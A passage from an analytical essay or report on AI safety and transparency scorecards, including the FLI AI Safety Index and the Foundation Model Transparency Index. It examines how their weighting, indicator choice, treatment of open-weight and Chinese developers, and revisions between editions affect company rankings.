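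News coverage may crowd out present harms more than the index's arithmetic does. Fortune's headline on Kulp's article called FLI's scorecard "an existential safety index", although existential safety is only one of its six domains. The article picked out that domain as perhaps the most glaring result, but it also discussed teenage suicides and chatbots' inappropriate conversations with minors, which Tegmark cited to argue that the harm is already here. In Cumming's release, Maharaj, one of the reviewers whom Axios describes as worried about advanced AI, talks about surveillance, psychosis and children's suicides. Both indicators that FLI added in 2026 belong to the Current Harms domain. The same people can care about both present and existential harms, so the two compete mostly for space in the index and in the news.

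### Whether extreme risks count for too little

Someone who shares FLI's fears could instead complain that its method gives Existential Safety too little weight. A company with an A in the other five domains and an F in Existential Safety would score 20/6, or 3.33, which is a B+. If AI could cause human extinction, it seems absurd to give a B+ to a company with no credible plan to prevent it.

Stein-Perlman, who took this view when he built AI Lab Watch, gave no company more than 27%. If FLI gave Existential Safety half of the total weight and split the rest equally among the other domains, Anthropic's score would fall to between 2.12 and 2.28, a C. Given its own priorities, FLI showed restraint in weighting the domain the same as the others. That is some evidence against the charge that it skews the index to favour its cause, though FLI may also have seen that an index devoted entirely to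 extinction would persuade fewer people.

The case for a larger weight depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how well anyone can grade preparation for it. Russell wants proof that the risk is as low as one in a hundred million, but neither the companies nor their critics have an accepted way to calculate it. Reviewers who grade a company's strategy are partly grading how well the company writes about the subject. Doubling the weight would also double the effect of their mistakes, so a publisher who thinks extinction matters most could reasonably keep the domain's weight at a sixth until the evidence improves.

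### Scorecards by industry and governments

Low grades help campaigners make the case for new rules, while high grades help companies argue against them and sell products. A developer that publishes its own safety comparison can choose the tests, the rivals and the settings. One of FLI's reviewers accused companies of "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when, for the largest risks, the differences between them are marginal.

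Industry bodies are a milder case. Staff from some of the graded companies helped to write MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, and MLCommons leaves out systems whose providers object. Like the ACU's missing votes, the omitted systems would probably have made the results look worse. MLCommons does name the developers concerned, so readers can allow for the missing systems, though they can't tell how those systems would have scored. Its secret prompts also limit how far members can prepare for the test.

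A scorecard's publisher may also favour a particular country. The World Bank belongs to the countries it was ranking, and China's importance to its fundraising gave senior officials a motive to please China. In AI, a national government may want its own companies to look safer than foreign ones. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, compared models from China's DeepSeek with American models. It measured how often each model repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, but not how often each repeated misleading claims favoured by the American government. Even if every model repeated its own government's line equally often, the American models would have come out ahead on this measure.

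Like FLI's indicator for the Superintelligence Statement, that measure compares a company or its models with the publisher's own position. It is also defensible, since an American agency might reasonably want to know whether a foreign model spreads foreign propaganda. The same evaluation tested how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's models or get them to help with malicious requests. Those results don't depend on the reader's politics, and another laboratory could repeat the tests.

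## Checking whether a scorecard favours one kind of company

A scorecard can be unfair even if nobody behind it has a cause to promote, because its indicators may suit some companies' way of working better than others'. Many indicators fit a company like OpenAI, which runs its models on its own computers and sells access to them. The developer of an open-weight model may have no accounts to suspend and no record of what people ask the model. If it gets a zero for lacking rules about suspending accounts, the score reflects its business model more than its care or openness.

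### The applicability test

To check for this, someone can go through the list and mark each indicator in one of three ways:

- It applies to every company. Any developer can say how it tested its model before release.
- It applies only to some companies. Only a company that can ban users needs an appeals process for bans.
- It applies to every company but is cheaper for some. A company that owns its data centres can look up the energy it used, while one that rents computers may have to ask its supplier.

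The tester then drops the indicators that apply only to some companies and recalculates every company's score on the common set. In an invented example, a scorecard has 20 indicators, four of which make sense only for hosted models. A company that hosts its model meets 12, including three of those four, and an open-weight developer meets 10, including none of the four. On the 16 common indicators, the hosting company scores 9 (56%) and the open-weight developer scores 10 (63%), so their order reverses. A second recalculation, without the indicators that are cheaper for some companies to meet, shows how much money and staff affect the scores.

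The common set leaves out indicators that matter to some readers. People who use a hosted chatbot, for example, may care a great deal about appeals, so a publisher should show both scores. Companies also have a reason to say that any indicator they fail doesn't apply to them, so someone else needs to decide which indicators apply.

### The dispute over BLOOM-Z

The fullest published argument of this kind concerns the first edition of FMTI. That edition gave 53 points to BLOOM-Z, an open-weight model from BigScience, a year-long research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face. Meta's Llama 2 came first with 54, and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 48.

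In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Researchers usually call a model transparent if they can get its weights, data and evaluation methods and check the work themselves. The four critics disclosed that each had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to an institution that had. They rescored BLOOM-Z at 87%, then at 85% in a corrected version on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models.

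Two members of the FMTI team, Rishi Bommasani and Shayne Longpre, also had ties to the project. Stanford CRFM disclosed that they had contributed to BLOOM, the model from which BigScience made BLOOM-Z. That makes it hard to attribute the low score to hostility to the project.

The critics counted more than ten questions that did not apply to BLOOM-Z. For example, Hugging Face could not know how many people the model affected, because anyone could download a copy and run it privately. Suppose there were exactly ten such questions and BLOOM-Z earned no points on them. The other companies' results depend on how many of the ten points they had earned:

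| Model | Published score | Score without the ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 54% | 49% to 60% |
| BLOOM-Z | 53% | 59% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 48% | 42% to 53% |

BLOOM-Z would overtake Llama 2 if Meta had earned at least two of the ten points. Meta quite possibly did, even though Llama 2 is also open-weight, because the FMTI judged Llama 2 by the terms of service of Microsoft's cloud platform, which hosted it.

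The test raises BLOOM-Z's score only to 59%, compared with the critics' 85%. Even if the FMTI team had awarded it all ten points, it would have had 63. Most of the critics' increase must therefore come from disagreements about the evidence. For instance, the critics say the FMTI team gave no credit for disclosing who owned the computers that trained BLOOM-Z, although the model's research paper names the owner. They also say BLOOM-Z lost at least seven points because the team did not accept its licence, which sets out what users may do, as a substitute for corporate terms of service.

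Hugging Face had a chance to correct such mistakes. According to Stanford CRFM, it was one of eight companies that contested their scores before publication. On average, each company disputed 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points. Either the scoring team had made few clear mistakes, or it kept interpretations that the critics thought were wrong.

An inapplicable question distorts a comparison only if another company gets credit for it. The critics' main examples were questions about the number of people affected and the market sectors in which people use the model. No company earned either point in 2023, so the two questions lowered every score equally and didn't affect the ranking.

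### Double counting and the value of open weights

The critics argued that FMTI gave extra weight to some subjects by splitting one question into several. A developer could earn one point for testing its model for unintentional harm and another if outsiders could reproduce the test. It could also earn one point each for describing the model's limitations, demonstrating them and having a third party evaluate them.

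The critics also complained that releasing the weights and the training data, the most basic forms of research transparency, earned only three points in 100. Two of those points came from a pair of questions about access to the data, which the critics also cited as an example of double counting. Merging the pair would have given open developers even less credit. Whether splitting a question favours one kind of company therefore depends on who earns the extra points.

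The FMTI team seems never to have published a point-by-point reply, but EleutherAI's version quotes some of the team's private messages. The team said that developers who release their weights score on six indicators, including change log and model access. The critics answered that OpenAI had earned five of the six for GPT-4 without releasing its weights. On these indicators, releasing weights therefore gave a developer an advantage of only one point over OpenAI. Stanford CRFM concedes in its paper that the release of weights, data and code "may be significantly underweighted".

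The critics were less convincing about risk. GPT-4 earned seven points for its risks and mitigations, and BLOOM-Z earned none. The critics argued that writing about possible harm doesn't make a developer more transparent, just as handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries doesn't make a gun company more transparent. That comparison fits the indicator for describing risks, but several of the other risk and mitigation indicators cover test results. A gun company that published how often its safety catch failed would be more transparent than one that kept the figure secret.

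### Credit for saying that a question does not apply

The FMTI team replied that a developer would earn the points on user data by stating that it doesn't store or sell any. The critics thought it was unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might later ask about.

For the next edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to write their own reports. StarCoder, an open-weight model from another collaboration that included Hugging Face, came first of 14 with 85 points. It earned every point for risks and usage policy, where BLOOM-Z had earned 0% and 20%. The two models came from different projects, but StarCoder's score shows that an open collaboration could satisfy most of the indicators when it answered them directly.

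But giving companies full credit when they say an indicator doesn't apply to them can overcompensate. The average score on the seven indicators about data workers rose from 17% to 50% in 2024, largely because three developers, including Microsoft and Mistral, said they used no outside workers. Bommasani and colleagues found that the average was 36% without those three, which implies that each of the three had earned all seven points.

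Suppose a developer has no outside workers, so the seven indicators about them don't apply, and it earns 50 of the other 93 points. Its score is 50% if it gets zero on the seven indicators, 57% if it gets full credit, and 54% (50/93) if the team drops them for that developer. Dropping them seems fairest, because the developer's score is then unaffected by questions about workers it doesn't have.

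Bommasani and colleagues report that several open developers still missed the points for mitigations because they had not stated that they applied none to the model. A sentence saying so could have raised their scores. Rewarding such a statement makes some sense in an index of disclosure, but it would be absurd in an index of safety.

### Why the open developers' high scores do not settle it

Open developers scored above average in both 2023 and 2025. In 2023 the three open developers averaged 51 points and the seven closed ones about 31. About 14 points of that gap came from the indicators on data, labour, computing and other inputs. The critics who called the scorecard biased against open developers had already noticed this apparent contradiction. They argued that open developers came out ahead despite the bias because the real difference in transparency was so large.

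The index may have put open developers at a disadvantage even if they scored higher on average. It may also have favoured them in ways that the critics overlooked. Average scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they combine what the companies did with how the index counted it. Telling them apart requires checking the indicators individually.

The averages also hide large differences between companies. In 2025 the five companies with open flagship models averaged about 50, against an overall mean of 41. Wan and colleagues found that two of them, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Without IBM, the open group's average would fall to about 39.

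IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found this group consistently more transparent than companies that focus on consumers. That partly supports the critics' view that FMTI rewards good commercial documentation. But business customers may demand information that consumers don't ask for, in which case companies like IBM really are more open and deserve their scores.

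### Mistral and the cost of losing control

After the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ranked it last in July 2026, Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. It said that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

Its argument covers two kinds of penalty that need separating. Some indicators penalise a developer for not running a hosted service, even though this makes nobody less safe. Others penalise it for a real loss of control. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, but a developer that has released its weights can't do any of this for the copies people have downloaded.

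| Indicator | Scorecard | Position of a developer that only releases weights | What a low score penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against enforcement | FMTI, 2023 | It has no accounts to suspend | Not being a hosted service |
| Publishing the system prompt, a model's standing instructions | FLI | Whoever runs the model writes the prompt | Not being a hosted service |
| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training) | FLI | It can't reliably stop users from retraining the model | Loss of control |
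| Identity checks on customers | AI Lab Watch | It can't check everyone who obtains a copy | Loss of control |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | FLI | It can run them before release | Neither |

Mistral is right that a careful business can add its own controls, but a criminal can just as easily remove them. Its point about scrutiny is stronger, because outside researchers can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission. FLI's reviewers could give credit for this under the indicator for supporting external safety research, which includes giving researchers access to models. But none of the 37 indicators gives credit for limiting the concentration of power, the benefit Mistral emphasises.

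Mistral would still get an F overall if FLI dropped its indicators on fine-tuning, watermarking and user privacy, even if that raised Mistral's Current Harms grade from an F to a C-. A C- is worth less than 2.0 and the domain is a sixth of the total, so Mistral's overall score would rise by less than 0.34. That would take it from 0.33 to below 0.67, short of the 0.7 needed for a D-.

Mistral also failed Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance & Accountability, where few of the indicators depend on hosting. FLI urges it to publish a safety framework and improve its benchmark results, and Mistral could do both while still releasing its weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose flagship models were also open-weight in FMTI's 2025 edition, got better Current Harms grades and higher overall scores than Mistral.

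Mistral also did badly on FMTI, which gives credit for open weights. Its score fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025, more than two-thirds of its 2024 score. Wan and colleagues do not list Mistral among the open developers they scored in 2025, which suggests that its flagship was no longer open-weight. Mistral also didn't write its own report that year, as it had in 2024, so some of the fall may reflect evidence that the FMTI team could not find.

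### AI Lab Watch's deployment criteria

AI Lab Watch drew a similar complaint when Zach Stein-Perlman launched it in 2024. One commenter said that its deployment category seemed to penalise companies for releasing weights, although it wasn't clear that doing so was bad at the time. The commenter added that Meta evidently weighed the risks, since it had withheld many image and video models because of deepfakes.

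The criteria were inconsistent about companies that release their model weights. One gave credit to such a company if it had named a risk-assessment result that would make it stop. Others gave credit only for specific precautions, such as identity checks on customers, which no company can impose on people who download a model. Someone who had advised Stein-Perlman on the project called this a bug. Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed and admitted that the site wrongly said some of them required private weights, but he didn't think correcting this would change any company's score.

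His adviser suggested giving credit to a company with a credible plan to adopt the precautions once its models became dangerous enough to need them. This would distinguish a developer that would stop releasing weights at a stated level of danger from one that would release anything, whereas both would fail a requirement for identity checks. But a plan is only a promise, and the adviser thought a company should earn credit for security only by demonstrating that its weights are protected.

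The case for leniency also depends on what the models can do. In 2024 the adviser thought that releasing a model such as Meta's Llama 3 70B would be good as part of a sound overall policy. FLI reports that by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working attacks without human guidance. Releasing the weights of a model like that would give criminals a permanent copy, so a heavy penalty would be reasonable. The same penalty would make little sense for a much weaker model. A fair indicator therefore has to consider the model's capabilities as well as how the company releases it.

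### Small developers

Lambert and colleagues called FMTI a "pay-to-win game" because a large company can hire people to write a document for every indicator. A report takes roughly the same amount of work whatever the developer's size. A 200-hour report would use 2% of a five-person team's working year but only 0.002% of a 5,000-person company's.

However, the results don't show large companies using their money to get high scores. Amazon came last in 2023 with 12 points and second to last in 2024. In 2025 Writer and AI21 Labs both beat Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. AI21 Labs had gained 50 points in the six months before the 2024 edition, so a small company can improve quickly if it wants to.

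But these were businesses that wanted to impress customers, and a university group or a few volunteers might find the work much harder. Bommasani and colleagues contacted 19 developers for the 2024 edition, and the five that did not take part do not appear in the results. If any of them stayed out because the work was too much, the published scores would not show it.

The 2024 changes made this trade-off worse in one respect. Asking developers to write their own reports let them explain which questions did not apply, but it also moved the work of finding evidence from the researchers to the developers. Bommasani and colleagues gave reducing the researchers' work as one of their reasons for the change. A publisher could reduce the burden on small developers by drafting their reports and asking them only for corrections.

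A scorecard can cost companies less to satisfy without lowering its standards. FLI grades companies of all sizes on the same scale. This is sensible for severe risks, because a dangerous model from a small company can do as much damage as one from a large company. It makes less sense for an indicator such as support for outside safety research, if reviewers reward the amount of money a company gives.

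### Chinese companies

FMTI's first edition left out East Asian developers that its team considered important, often because they had published too little to assess. Chinese companies first appeared in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below the mean but well above two American companies, xAI and Midjourney. Wan and colleagues found that American companies scored slightly higher than others overall, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

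FLI gives its reviewers a short briefing on Chinese regulation in each domain, covering binding laws, local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance. It wants reviewers to judge Chinese companies in the context of these rules, and not to assume that a responsible company regulates itself and publishes the documents to prove it, as American and European companies often do.

A reviewer who learns from the briefing that the law already requires a precaution may stop treating the lack of a company policy as proof of neglect. But the briefing can't show whether a company obeys the law, or what the company tells only a regulator.

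It also leaves the indicators unchanged. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators cover participation in a G7 reporting scheme and the European Union's code of practice. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU, so a company that operates mostly in China has less reason to take part. With equal weights, a company that got full credit on both indicators instead of none would gain about 0.13 points overall. That could raise Z.ai from a D- to a D, still well behind Meta.

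The briefing may even make the grades harder to interpret. FLI says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment", which would mean the reviewers were partly grading China's laws. But DeepSeek scored only about half as much as the other two under the same national laws, so differences between the companies must also have counted.

FLI's reviewers described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. Yet FLI reports that several American companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and it treats those frameworks as evidence about the companies. The comparison isn't exact, because the American companies had to write policies that outsiders could examine. But if FLI gives Chinese companies little credit for obeying the law,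 it should treat American companies the same way, and grade what the law requires separately from what each company does beyond it.

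## What happens after publication: company responses and revised indicators

Scorecard publishers hope their grades will lead companies to do better, and some companies do seem to respond. But publishers usually change some of their questions between editions, so a different grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company has changed.

### How companies have responded

The largest response so far came in FMTI's second edition. Six months after giving ten developers an average of 37 points, the team asked companies to write their own reports on the same 100 indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that all eight returning developers scored higher. The edition's 14 companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They earned 51% of the points on computing, compared with 17% for the companies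 in the first edition.

AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 points, while OpenAI went from 48 to 49. Both submitted the same model as before, so AI21 Labs earned its extra points by disclosing more about it. Wan and colleagues found that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind that model in 2024 but gave none of these figures for its newer model in 2025. OpenAI also didn't name its computing provider in 2025, after identifying it as Microsoft Azure in 2024.

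Companies can also raise their scores before publication. In 2025 the FMTI team sent each company its provisional scores and gave it a week to begin responding. On average, companies clarified or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final mean score. Part of that gain came from some companies pointing to information that the team had misread or missed.

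Other companies explain why they won't answer. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence response to 27 indicators, calling the information proprietary. Google acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose information on 30 indicators, and sometimes gave a specific reason, such as the risk that figures on its computing would help competitors work out its methods. These responses earn no points, but readers at least learn that the company is withholding the information on purpose.

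Some companies stop taking part. Only seven of the 14 that wrote reports in 2024 did so again in 2025. Of the companies that declined in 2025, one said it wasn't an AI developer, one said its team was too busy, and one said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses. The last excuse is weak, because the three top scorers that year all sell mainly to businesses.

Participation in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey has grown less steadily than the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, suggests. He told Axios that companies showed little or no interest at first and that more than half now take part. But Cumming reported five participants in December 2025, when FLI graded eight companies, and there were still five in July 2026, when it graded nine. Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out.

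Tegmark also said the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and he has an obvious interest in believing it. According to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges over the same period to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

### Whether the grades caused the changes

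The new disclosures and weaker pledges don't show whether FMTI and FLI's index influenced the companies. The companies might have disclosed more anyway, or weakened their pledges further without the index. They were also responding to new laws, lawsuits, customers and rivals. To isolate the effect of a grade, a researcher would need to compare graded companies with similar ungraded ones.

Bommasani and colleagues describe a study of face recognition that came close to showing that publishing results led companies to improve. In 2017, researchers tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that they worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' systems again and added systems from Amazon and Kairos. The original three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps as large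 as the first three had in 2017. If the whole industry had been improving at the same rate, Amazon and Kairos should have had smaller gaps too.

FMTI's 2024 edition allows a similar comparison, because it covered eight companies from the first edition and six new ones. Both groups averaged about 58 points, so having been graded before seems to have made little difference, and most of the gain probably came from writing a report. But the comparison is imperfect, because the new companies could read the published indicators before writing their reports, and all 14 companies had agreed to take part.

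Interviews can help where comparisons aren't possible. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's 2022 study of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which graded 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the index team's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence. Interviews can show how a grade helps an employee argue for a change, but not what the company would have done without the grade.

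The strongest evidence that a published grade can backfire comes from medicine. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?*, a 2003 paper by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, compared elderly heart patients in those two states with patients elsewhere, before and after the change. It found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients did worse, at least in the short run. A surgeon could improve a published death rate by operating better or by avoiding risky patients, and readers couldn't tell which from the rate alone.

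Grades can also work as intended. In a 2010 paper, *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied what happened when KLD, an ESG rating agency, extended its ratings to more companies. The newly rated companies that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. Both studies had a comparison group and measured something beyond the published grade, such as patients' health. Nobody has yet done the same for an AI safety scorecard, and it would be difficult, because FLI already grades nearly all the leading companies, which leaves few for comparison, and there are few independent measures of their safety.

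### When an indicator becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials try to use them for control. People now use Goodhart's law more broadly to mean that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target.

Suppose there are five careful companies and five careless ones. Before anyone grades them, four of the careful companies and one of the careless ones publish a whistleblowing policy, so a company with a policy has an 80% chance of being careful. Then a scorecard starts giving a point for having a policy. Now all five careful companies and four of the careless ones have one, and the chance that a company with a policy is careful falls to 5/9, or 56%. The average score on the indicator has risen from 50% to 90%, although no company has become more careful.

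Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a wider effect they call reactivity, in which people change what they do because someone is measuring them. *Rankings and Reactivity*, their 2007 paper on American law schools, describes schools that spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores because those scores counted in the *U.S. News* ranking. Some moved students with lower scores into part-time programmes that the ranking left out. The ranking also used a survey of schools' reputations, and survey respondents who knew little about a school could rely on its earlier rank, which helped keep the rankings stable.

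Earlier results could similarly influence reviewers at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Four of the seven reviewers in July 2026 had served on the panel for the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). A reviewer who remembers Anthropic as the leader may read ambiguous evidence in the company's favour. FLI could test for this by removing company names from some of the evidence, although an expert would probably recognise many of the documents.

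AI companies already write with the graders in mind. IBM, for example, copied the format of FMTI's example answers. IBM advertises its Granite models to businesses as offering "enterprise-grade trust", so it has a commercial reason to want a high score, though that doesn't make its answers false.

Indicators are harder to game when satisfying them takes substantial effort or sacrifice. FLI advises several companies to publicise a whistleblower policy, which a careless company could do in a week. It also advises OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI did that only for a better grade, its leaders would still have lost the power. Goodhart's law is less of a problem when an indicator is itself a safeguard and not just a sign that a company is careful.

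### From scorecards to laws

Scorecards can also influence companies indirectly, by giving lawmakers a list of things to require. Legal requirements would apply even to companies that don't care about their grades. According to Wan and colleagues, the first FMTI contributed to the European Union's transparency rules for general-purpose models and to a bill in the US Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act.

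FMTI and EU law now influence each other. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the FMTI team matched its 2025 indicators to the official template for those summaries. Wan and colleagues expect the law to raise scores from 2026 onwards. If it does, the increase will reflect compliance with the law, and FMTI will deserve credit only to the extent that it helped shape that law.

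### FMTI's rise and fall

A publisher can respond to Goodhart's law by replacing questions that have become too easy or out of date, but then its scores from different years are no longer directly comparable. FMTI's average went from 37 to 58 to 41, and the team changed something important each time:

| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Who gathered the evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
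| 2023 | The original 100 | 10 | The FMTI team | 37 |
| 2024 | The same 100 | 14 | The companies | 58 |
| 2025 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 13 | 7 companies, and the team for the other 6 | 41 |

The questions and the standard for earning a point stayed the same, so easier questions can't explain the first rise. The new way of gathering evidence could explain part of it. In 2023 a company got no credit for a public fact that the team failed to find, but in 2024 it could include that fact in its report. Wan and colleagues still attribute much of the improvement to information that companies had not published before.

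The fall is harder to explain. Wan and colleagues write in their summary that earlier progress "has deteriorated", and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats that transparency declined in 2025. In the body of their paper, however, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the indicators, the companies and the method of reporting may all have contributed. Their scores allow a rough check on the last two:

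| Companies included | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

About 11 points of the 17-point drop therefore come from FMTI scoring a different set of companies. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025. Two of the nine returning companies, Anthropic and Mistral, didn't write their own reports in 2025, and the average for the other seven fell by only 1.9 points.

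Individual companies' scores changed much more than that small average. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. Without IBM, the other six would have fallen by about 7 points on average. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so a change in who gathered the evidence can't explain its fall. It had published a technical report for Llama 2 but didn't publish one for Llama 4, and it no longer said which behaviours it permits or prohibits in its model. Some companies became less open, but the typical company changed much less than the headline fall of 17 points suggests.

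### Comparing only the questions that stayed the same

None of these calculations removes the effect of the new indicators. To do that, someone has to score the same companies on the indicators that appear in both editions, with the same standard for earning a point. Take an invented company and a scorecard with ten indicators, four of which the publisher replaces with harder ones:

| | First edition | Second edition |
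|---|---|---|
| Points on the six indicators in both editions | 4 | 5 |
| Points on the four old indicators | 3 | – |
| Points on the four new indicators | – | 0 |
| Total out of ten | 7 | 5 |

The company's score falls from 70% to 50%, but on the six common indicators it rises from 67% to 83%. The change in its total has two parts:

change in total = change on common indicators + (points on new indicators − points on old indicators)

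Here that is 1 + (0 − 3), or −2. The company gained one point on the questions that allow a fair comparison and lost three because the publisher changed the others. It may not have done anything worse than before.

The method fails if the publisher keeps an indicator's name but changes what earns the point. For example, FMTI's question about a model's capabilities became much stricter in 2025, so the two versions don't belong in a common set. The team could instead apply the new standard to a company's old answer. That would work for some of the 36 adapted indicators but would be unfair where the old question didn't require the detail that the new one does.

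Wan and colleagues did part of this. They compared the answers that the nine companies in both editions gave on the nine unchanged indicators, but they described the changes in words and did not report a total for each year. Their table of examples lists only answers that got worse, such as Amazon's vaguer account of how it labels new versions of its models, so it can't show whether companies became less open overall.

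FMTI publishes its scores for individual indicators, so anyone could calculate the missing totals from 81 company-indicator pairs per year. But with only nine common indicators, a single point changes a company's score by 11 percentage points, and the set can't cover subjects that FMTI added in 2025. A publisher that wants a reliable trend has to decide before the revision which questions to keep, and keep enough of them to represent each main subject.

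### FLI's trend arrows

FLI has changed its list of indicators in every edition. It graded six companies on 42 indicators in 2024 and seven on 33 in July 2025. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) lists those seven companies. FLI then graded eight companies on 35 indicators in December 2025 and nine on 37 in July 2026. The best overall grade rose from a C in the first edition to a C+ in the latest, but the indicators and three of the seven reviewers were different, so the rise is weak evidence that companies improved.

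FLI prints arrows that compare each grade only with the previous edition's, which avoids the longest comparisons. In July 2026, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got downward arrows and Meta got an upward one. FLI says it keeps its indicators "largely stable" so that it can track companies over time. That is a fair description of this edition, which changed only by adding the two Current Harms indicators on major safety incidents and military use.

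The two additions could still have affected the arrows. Suppose reviewers weight the nine Current Harms indicators equally, and a company averages *a* on the seven old ones and *b* on the two new ones. Because the domain is a sixth of the overall score, adding the new indicators changes that score by

1/6 × 2/9 × (b − a) = (b − a)/27

OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. The new indicators would explain the whole fall if OpenAI scored about 0.8 grade points lower on them than on the old ones. A gap of about 0.3 would have been enough to bring its score below 2.3, where a C+ starts. A gap of that size is quite plausible for a company facing lawsuits over users' suicides. OpenAI's downward arrow may therefore mean only that FLI began to count something it had not counted separately before.

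The same explanation doesn't work for the other arrows. xAI lost 0.52 points and DeepSeek 0.55, so each would have needed a gap of about 14 grade points on a scale that ends at 4.3. Z.ai's fall of at least 0.22 and Meta's rise of 0.22 are also too large. Reviewers can give one indicator more weight than the others, and they did criticise xAI severely over sexualised images. But even if only Current Harms had changed, xAI's grade there would have needed to fall by about 3.1 points, roughly from a B to an F, which is hard to believe for a company that had a D overall.

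Reviewers' standards may also have risen. FLI tells them to grade against absolute standards, but they still have to decide what counts as adequate for the models companies now build. A precaution that was good enough for a weaker model may be inadequate for one that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. A company that kept the same precautions while building such a model could reasonably get a lower grade, though a reader who sees the arrow might assume the company had dropped some.

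Nobody outside FLI can apply the common-indicator method to its index, because reviewers give one letter grade for a whole domain. FLI could solve this without publishing individual reviewers' grades. When it adds indicators to a domain, it could ask reviewers for two grades in that domain, one based on the old list and one on the new. In July 2026 this would have required at most nine extra grades from each reviewer. FLI could then have used the old list for its arrows and the new one for its grades.

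## Opening the choices to scrutiny and challenge

A scorecard is transparent if outsiders can see how its publisher made each choice and can repeat the work, and contestable if they can get a choice changed. A publisher can offer either one without the other. The critics who rescored BLOOM-Z could see FMTI's questions and scores, but the published score stayed at 53. World Bank staff improved China's ranking in private, so the ranking could be changed without outside scrutiny.

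### A reason for each indicator

The Future of Life Institute publishes a grading sheet for every indicator, with a definition, a paragraph headed "Why it matters" and the evidence on each company. Its seven reviewers graded from these sheets, so anyone who distrusts the grades could recruit another panel to grade the same evidence.

A published reason also gives critics a specific claim to dispute. FLI justifies its indicator on testing for dangerous capabilities by saying that severe, unlikely threats require foresight, whereas "market forces often suffice" for more routine risks. Someone who cares mainly about present harms could point to the wrongful-death lawsuits that FLI describes in the same document, which suggest that market forces often don't suffice. The sheet also lists the dangers companies should test for first, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception. It doesn't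 explain why FLI chose those, although one of FLI's own reviewers criticised the companies for "no discussion of how risks are chosen".

Writing a paragraph to justify each indicator takes little work, but a publisher can find a plausible reason for almost any indicator after choosing it. The justification would be more useful if the publisher also stated what would make it drop the indicator, such as every company passing it two years in a row.

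### A quotation and an argument for each score

SaferAI documents its scoring in the most detail. Stelling and colleagues support their 780 scores with quotations and more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggested improvements, or about 130 words per score.

Readers can use this to question scores, such as those on their criterion for explaining which risks a framework leaves out. Cohere gave a reason for its omissions but scored 10% or less. OpenAI scored above 10%, although it listed the conditions a risk has to meet for inclusion without explaining why the risks it left out fail them. Meta scored 10% or less, even though Stelling and colleagues describe its framework in the same terms as OpenAI's. Cohere could argue that it came closer than OpenAI to meeting the criterion, and Meta could ask what OpenAI did better.

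SaferAI may have good answers to both. But the process Stelling and colleagues describe involves only their own team and gives companies no procedure for objecting. So although SaferAI's scores are very transparent, a company that wants one changed has to rely on the team's goodwill.

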